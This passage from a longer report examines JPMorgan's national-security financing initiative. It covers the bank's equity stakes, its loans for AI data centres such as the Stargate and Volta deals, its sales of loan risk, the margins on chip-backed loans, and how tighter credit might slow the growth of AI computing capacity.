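The comparison makes the bank's progress look somewhat better than it was, because the initiative grew while the target did not. Nearly a third of the first year's activity took place outside the United States. Without it, the total would be roughly $155 billion, close to the yearly average. Leaving out that activity is probably too strict, since JPMorgan never said the original $1.5 trillion excluded foreign deals.

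There appears to be no public figure for how much went to AI, or to any of the five areas. It is also unclear whether ordinary data-centre loans count, though they probably can, since Dimon named data centres among the technologies the initiative would advance. JPMorganChase's *America's strategic edge in an evolving energy landscape* describes a project that supplies data centres without affecting the surrounding grid, "thus enhancing grid resiliency". By that reasoning, a loan for a data centre's private power plant could count as energy security.

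The Abilene loans came too early to count toward the first-year total of $230 billion, but the $6.92 billion QTS loan of December 2025 fell within the period. The full loan would make up 3% of the total. If the 11 lenders split it equally, JPMorgan's share would make up about 0.3%.

Share sales could make a much larger difference. SpaceX's $86.2 billion IPO, in which JPMorgan took part, might qualify because aerospace is one of the initiative's areas. If JPMorgan counted the full amount, the deal would make up 37% of the first-year total. There is no evidence that it did, but without a published counting rule, readers cannot tell whether the total reflects heavy lending or a few huge share sales.

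### Which companies received equity

JPMorgan's update did not name the companies it had bought stakes in, but company announcements and press reports identify at least five. The clearest AI investment is in Shield AI, which develops software that flies military aircraft and drones without a pilot. In March 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced that it was raising $1.5 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion. The investment firm Advent International was leading the round, with JPMorgan's Strategic Investment Group as co-leader.

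Hadrian builds factories where people work alongside AI and robots, and is particularly interested in making munitions and autonomous systems. JPMorgan was "anchor co-lead" of Hadrian's $1.37 billion funding round in August, according to Washington Technology's *Hadrian fetches $1.37B to add more automation-intensive factories* (2026). Hadrian uses AI in manufacturing, so the investment does little to fund AI development.

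JPMorgan was one of four lead investors in a $1 billion round for Base Power, according to North American Clean Energy's *Base Power Announces $1B Series D and Launches Base Core*. Base Power installs batteries at homes and works with electricity utilities. More storage may help a grid cope with demand from data centres, but the investment's connection to AI is indirect.

The other two investments are further from AI. JPMorgan co-led an $800 million funding round for Castelion, which develops hypersonic missiles, according to Davis Polk's *Castelion $800 million Series C financing*. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon spent years warning about America’s reliance on China* that the bank also paid $75 million for 2.7% of Perpetua Resources, which is developing an antimony mine in Idaho.

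These five investments cannot account for the full $5 billion. The four funding rounds raised $4.67 billion from all investors combined, and Perpetua adds only $75 million. If the lead investors had split each round equally and nobody else had contributed, JPMorgan's total for the five companies would be about $1.6 billion. The real figure could be higher or lower, but much of the $5 billion probably went to companies not on this list.

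One of the new stakes may be in Prometheus, an AI startup co-led by Jeff Bezos that wants to build an "artificial general engineer". Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) listed JPMorgan among the startup's investors. The bank said its new stakes included frontier technologies, which would fit Prometheus, but nothing public shows that the money came from the initiative. If it did, the initiative has backed a company co-led by Bezos, who is one of its own advisers.

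None of the initiative's known stakes is in a chip or quantum company. Shares in the quantum computer makers D-Wave and IonQ rose more than 20% on the day the initiative launched, although JPMorgan had only named quantum computing as a priority. Before the initiative existed, the bank led a $300 million funding round for the quantum company Quantinuum, as FStech's *JPMorgan Chase Leads 300 Million Funding Round In Quantum Computing Firm* reported.

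### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Many of the deals would probably have happened anyway. JPMorgan had planned on $1 trillion of this business without the initiative, and the first year coincided with a boom in borrowing for data centres and with very large share sales. The initiative therefore did not necessarily cause the $130 billion of deals above the old forecast. Comparing JPMorgan's growth in these industries with that of rival banks would be a better test, but that comparison cannot be made from the published results.

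The equity investments are more likely to be ones JPMorgan would not otherwise have made, since it set up a new group and set aside money for them, but they may have made less difference to the companies. Hadrian's round had five other co-leaders and many other investors, so the company could probably have raised much of the money without JPMorgan.

Jeff Barrington, a managing director at the mergers advisory firm Windsor Drake, doubts that patriotism explains the bank's choices. "The bank is following the capital that the state is effectively guiding," he told Osmonbekov. This explanation fits critical minerals well, since the Pentagon plans to spend $5 billion on their supply chains over two fiscal years. It fits AI data centres less well, because most demand for them comes from private companies.

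JPMorgan's release launching the initiative acknowledged a commercial motive, citing "expected business opportunities" as a reason to hire more bankers. Dimon has argued that national security requires investment as well as policies that encourage growth.

Rival banks see the same opportunity. Morgan Stanley has said it will facilitate roughly $1.5 trillion for technology and infrastructure over ten years, and Bank of America plans to invest $250 billion in US digital and infrastructure projects by July 2027, BNN Bloomberg reported. A creditworthy data-centre developer that JPMorgan turned down could therefore seek financing from other large banks.

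## Who bears the risk, and how credit affects the pace of AI

A developer that JPMorgan turns down can try another bank, but every bank limits how much AI debt it will keep. The Irish Times reported that the lenders would take over the land and the data centre at Abilene if Oracle stopped paying. JPMorgan's loss would depend on how much of the debt it had already passed to others.

### Why a bank passes loans on

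Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. Riskier loans require more capital. JPMorgan's core capital was 13.9% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of September 2026, according to 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), an account of the bank's October earnings call. At that ratio, a $1 billion loan that counts in full toward risk-weighted assets ties up $139 million of capital, which the bank can use for another loan if it sells the first.

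JPMorgan is not short of capital overall. It had about $30 billion more than it needed, enough to support

$30 billion ÷ 13.9% = about $216 billion of new loans.

JPMorgan's risk-weighted assets grew by about $52 billion in the third quarter, so the surplus would cover roughly a year of growth at that pace, not counting new profits.

Limits on concentration probably matter more. US law generally caps a national bank's lending to one borrower at 15% of its capital, or 25% if easily sold collateral backs the amount above 15%. Banks also set their own limits for each company and industry. AI loans are hard to fit within these limits because separate borrowers often rely on the same customer. A bank that lends to both Crusoe and Vantage, for example, is counting on Oracle's rent, and indirectly on OpenAI.

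### The $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin

JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading about $38 billion of loans for two Stargate campuses by September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). Vantage is developing the sites for Oracle, which will use them to supply OpenAI. The Edge Singapore reported that October that the loans were $23.25 billion for the Texas site and $14.75 billion for the Wisconsin site. Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, SMBC and Société Générale had also underwritten parts of the debt. Investors were eager for such debt at the time, and banks competed to underwrite it against private credit firms, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

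By spring 2026 the loans had become hard to sell. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that JPMorgan and MUFG had spent months trying to spread them more widely, and that some banks had offered their portions to non-bank buyers at a discount. Individual banks were reaching their internal limits. Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said the sums were so large that banks quickly started "choking".

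The amount of similar debt seems to have been a large part of the problem. About 20 banks were providing another $18 billion for an Oracle-leased campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). The four banks running that loan were MUFG, SMBC, BNP Paribas and Goldman Sachs, not JPMorgan, and all four also had parts of the $38 billion. PFI's *DC deals go short* reported that some project lenders worried data centres would take over their entire loan book. Those lenders would probably be less willing to buy part of another bank's Oracle loan.

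The sellers therefore looked for other buyers. PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance* described banks offering stakes in Oracle-backed construction loans to private lenders that specialise in commercial property. In November 2026 the Dutch bank ING and Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of data-centre debt, some of it for Oracle projects, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). One of their concerns was that regulation might tighten after the US midterm elections.

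A $500 million sale by an unnamed seller appears to be part of the same effort. Ehsan (2026) reports in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that it included about a dozen loans, one of them for a Stargate site where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice. Such a notice claims that events outside a company's control excuse it from a contractual duty, so lenders who depend on Oracle's rent would want to know which duty it covers.

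HSBC sold a $300 million position in the debt of an Oracle Stargate data centre for about 85 cents on the dollar, or about $45 million below face value, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026). The location of the data centre is not public. HSBC was not among the seven banks linked in 2025 to the $38 billion in loans for the Texas and Wisconsin sites, though it could have joined later, and the debt could equally belong to New Mexico or another campus. The sale gives some indication of what buyers would pay for Stargate debt, but it does not establish the price of the Texas and Wisconsin loans.

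JPMorgan's remaining share of those loans is also unknown. If it still held a fifth, or $7.6 billion, a fall in their value to 85 cents on the dollar would cost it $1.1 billion. That is around 7% of the $15.3 billion it earned in the third quarter, a painful loss but not one that would threaten the bank.

### Volta

JPMorgan limited its risk on Volta before making the loan. It began approaching lenders about a $5 billion package in August 2026, when the neocloud was seven months old, according to *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026). Volta had raised $300 million of equity that month. Its backers include Nvidia and Michael Dell, who sits on the advisory council of JPMorgan's Security and Resiliency Initiative.

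By October Goldman Sachs was leading the deal alongside JPMorgan. The terms, which 李 set out in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, divided the money into two six-year loans:

- The banks underwrote $1.3 billion, which provides cash collateral for letters of credit, or bank guarantees, on Volta's data-centre lease.
- They offered $3.712 billion on a best-efforts basis. Volta would use this money to buy about 36,000 Nvidia chips.

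Volta would therefore have to cover any shortfall in the chip loan. The lease loan was probably easier to underwrite because its proceeds stay in cash as collateral, while chips lose value as newer ones come out.

Both loans paid interest of 625 to 650 basis points over SOFR, and investors could buy them for 97 to 98 cents on the dollar. The interest and discount together gave a yield of 11.21% to 11.75%. Neither loan had a credit rating. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw the high rates and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous.

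Lenders had reason to be cautious. Anthropic has agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years, but Volta's lease on the Norwegian site runs for 16 years, and Volta cannot leave before year ten. The landlord, the bitcoin miner Bitdeer, values the lease at about $4.7 billion. At the average rent, Volta would owe nearly $1.2 billion for the four years after Anthropic's contract ends, and no customer has yet committed to cover it. The chip lenders are better protected than the landlord because their loan lasts about as long as Anthropic's contract.

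Investors had until 14 October to commit. There seems to be no public account of how much they took or whether the banks had to improve the terms, so it is unclear whether Volta got the money for its chips.

### Keeping the loan and selling the risk

EconoTimes reported that JPMorgan and Citigroup sought investors for synthetic risk transfers on AI loans in November 2026. The stated aim was to make room for more AI lending. Banks also often adjust their balance sheets towards the end of the year. The size and price of the deals are not public.

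In a simplified example of such a transfer, a bank has five data-centre loans of $1 billion each. Investors agree to cover the first $500 million of losses in return for $50 million a year, and usually hand over the $500 million at the start. If the loans lose $200 million, the investors bear all of it, but if the loans lose $800 million, the investors bear $500 million and the bank bears the other $300 million. Because the investors take the first losses, regulators may let the bank hold less capital against the loans.

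The example also shows why AI loans are hard to insure in this way. A typical transfer covers many loans to unrelated companies, and only a few are likely to fail together. Here a single failed campus could use up the investors' entire $500 million. The Decoder reported that Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers data-centre deals riskier than typical transfers because they involve only a handful of operators and construction can fail or run far over budget.

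The investors are mostly credit funds and insurers, so losses could eventually reach pension savers and policyholders. According to 李, the Bank of England has warned that banks may still bear some of the risk indirectly because they lend to private credit funds. If a fund borrowed from JPMorgan to invest in one of these transfers, JPMorgan would have exchanged the risk of a data-centre loan for the risk that the fund could not repay.

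The Bank of England's November 2026 Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). EconoTimes cited a Bank of England warning that large cloud companies' potential exposure to AI, which is not an estimate of bank lending, exceeds $4 trillion.

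### What JPMorgan's executives have said

Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, has said the bank's exposure to AI spans construction loans, stock markets and working-capital credit lines, 李 wrote. There appears to be no public figure for the total. Adding up the known loans would miss, for example, money JPMorgan lends to investors who hold AI shares.

Analysts raised the risk of AI concentration on the October earnings call. Management said JPMorgan had tightened its credit standards, but it was discussing interest rates and the wider economy, so the comment is weak evidence of a retreat from AI. Dimon said the bank had cut share buybacks from about $7 billion to $1 billion because it had better uses for the money in its own business, not because of capital rules or a gloomy outlook. At a 13.9% capital ratio, the $6 billion difference could support about $43 billion of loans.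 Dimon's explanation is consistent with the bank wanting to lend more, though not necessarily to AI companies.

JPMorgan could also lose money if AI succeeds, because AI may take business from software companies the bank has lent to. Barnum told investors in February 2026 that the bank's exposure to the software industry was small relative to its overall size, according to Goldstein's *JPMorgan gets peppered with AI questions as it details software exposure*.

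Other bank chiefs differ in tone. Goldman's David Solomon said that "no one knows how the demands for capital and compute will evolve" (BNN Bloomberg, *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount*, 2026). Citigroup's Jane Fraser saw no slowdown in AI investment and said there was "simply not enough compute". Solomon's caution is more surprising because both banks earn fees from the boom.

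### What dearer credit adds to the cost of computing

Loans to buy chips became more expensive during 2026, but their price depended even more on the customer behind the loan. The margins below are in percentage points over the benchmark, and those for October and November are the terms the banks offered to investors.

| Borrower and month | Loan | Main customers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 |
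| CoreWeave, May | $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.5 |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Anthropic and two trading firms | 5.5 |
| Volta, October | $3.7 billion | Anthropic | 6.25–6.5 |
| CoreWeave, November | $4.3 billion | Meta | 3.25 |

The March loan was rated A3, comfortably investment grade, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). JPMorgan was among its arrangers. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) put the Meta contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more. The November loan also relies on a Meta contract, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), yet its margin is one percentage point higher. This difference is the best available measure of how much the market itself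 tightened, although other terms may differ.

Strong demand in May let CoreWeave cut the margin by half a point while selling a $3.1 billion loan, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. In August, the margin on a $2.6 billion loan rose during the sale from an initial 4.25–4.5 points to 5.5, and the price fell from 99 to 97 cents on the dollar, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave still had more orders than it needed. Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* (2026) reported that Lambda, a smaller neocloud, borrowed $926 million at a margin of only 3 points because its customer had an investment-grade rating.

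Volta's margin is at least 4 points above that of CoreWeave's March loan. Perhaps one of those points comes from the tighter market and the other three from the weaker credit of Volta and its customer. On the full chip loan, the extra interest is

$3.712 billion × 4% = about $148 million a year.

If all 36,000 chips are available around the clock, they provide 315 million chip-hours a year, so the extra cost is

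$148 million ÷ 315 million = $0.47 per chip-hour.

Anthropic's $10 billion contract, spread over six years of the same chips, works out to a rental price of roughly $5.28 per chip-hour. The extra interest is about 9% of that price and would shrink as Volta repaid the loan.

Anthropic agreed to its contract before Volta had priced the debt, so the higher interest probably comes out of Volta's profit at first. That profit may be small. At an assumed interest rate of 10.5%, equal yearly payments on the chip loan would take about $865 million of the $1.67 billion that Anthropic pays in an average year. Volta also has to cover rent, electricity and the other loan. More expensive credit may therefore have little effect on the price of existing contracts but make the next project not worth building.

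### Does credit set the pace?

Credit clearly lets some computing power be built sooner. Volta's chip loan is about $103,000 per chip, so the company's $300 million of equity would have bought fewer than 3,000 of the 36,000 chips. The site is due to supply Anthropic in two phases through March 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* (2026). If the loan failed, Anthropic would probably have to wait for that capacity or find it elsewhere. OpenAI said in November 2025 that a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on its growth, though it was seeking more data centres and so had an incentive to say this.

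While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the 33,000 AI chips that Volta could no longer afford to another buyer, quite possibly a hyperscaler with plenty of cash. The figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) add up to as much as $740 billion in planned 2026 spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The entire $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin is about 5% of that, and its borrowers will spend it over more than one year. Tighter credit for neoclouds may therefore affect who owns the chips more than how many exist.

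However, even hyperscalers now borrow heavily. In its story on the Bank of England's warning, Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A general loss of confidence among bond investors would have a wider effect than any decision by JPMorgan.

Other lenders can often replace a single bank. The New Mexico loan went ahead without JPMorgan in a leading role, and in April 2026 the bond manager Pimco was in talks with Bank of America over about $14 billion of debt for an Oracle campus in Michigan, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). Nvidia was also in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for the neocloud Nscale, which plans a 460-megawatt site for Anthropic, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic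 Project*.

But the replacements have limits too. 李 noted that Blue Owl failed to raise outside money for a $4 billion CoreWeave data centre. Lenders also tend to become nervous at the same time. If JPMorgan declined a project because it had reached its Oracle limit, a bank with fewer Oracle loans could step in, but most rivals would hesitate too if the reason was that investors no longer trusted AI revenue.

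Some projects would be late even with unlimited credit, because they also need chips, a power connection and permission to build. Extra money may only raise the price of whatever is scarce. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, partly to protect a $550 million project. According to *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026), local opposition has not slowed the biggest banks' lending but has made them rethink how they manage the risk. This suggests that opposition stops particular sites more often than it stops lending, which can move to another state.

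The pace of chip sales helps put a size on the effect of credit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If tighter credit reduced sales by 10% and growth then continued at the same rate, sales would reach any given level later by

9 months × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.4 months.

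A 25% reduction would delay computing power by 3.7 months. AI progress could slow by less, because labs also use their chips to serve customers and could move some of those chips to research if supply fell short.

A credit bust would do more damage than a gradual rise in interest rates. 李 reported that Goldman Sachs strategists expected about 5% of US leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies) to default in 2027, with lenders recovering 56 cents on the dollar. That implies a yearly loss of about 2.2% of the money lent. On average, Volta's margin of at least 6.25 points would more than cover such a loss. But many loans depend on the same few AI customers, so the defaults could come together, when used chips would also be hard to sell.

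Lenders who had just taken such losses would probably refuse new projects for a while, including sound ones. By the same formula, halving chip sales would cause a delay of nine months, or longer if growth did not resume immediately. Most chips already in place would keep running, perhaps under new owners who had bought them cheaply and could charge the labs less.
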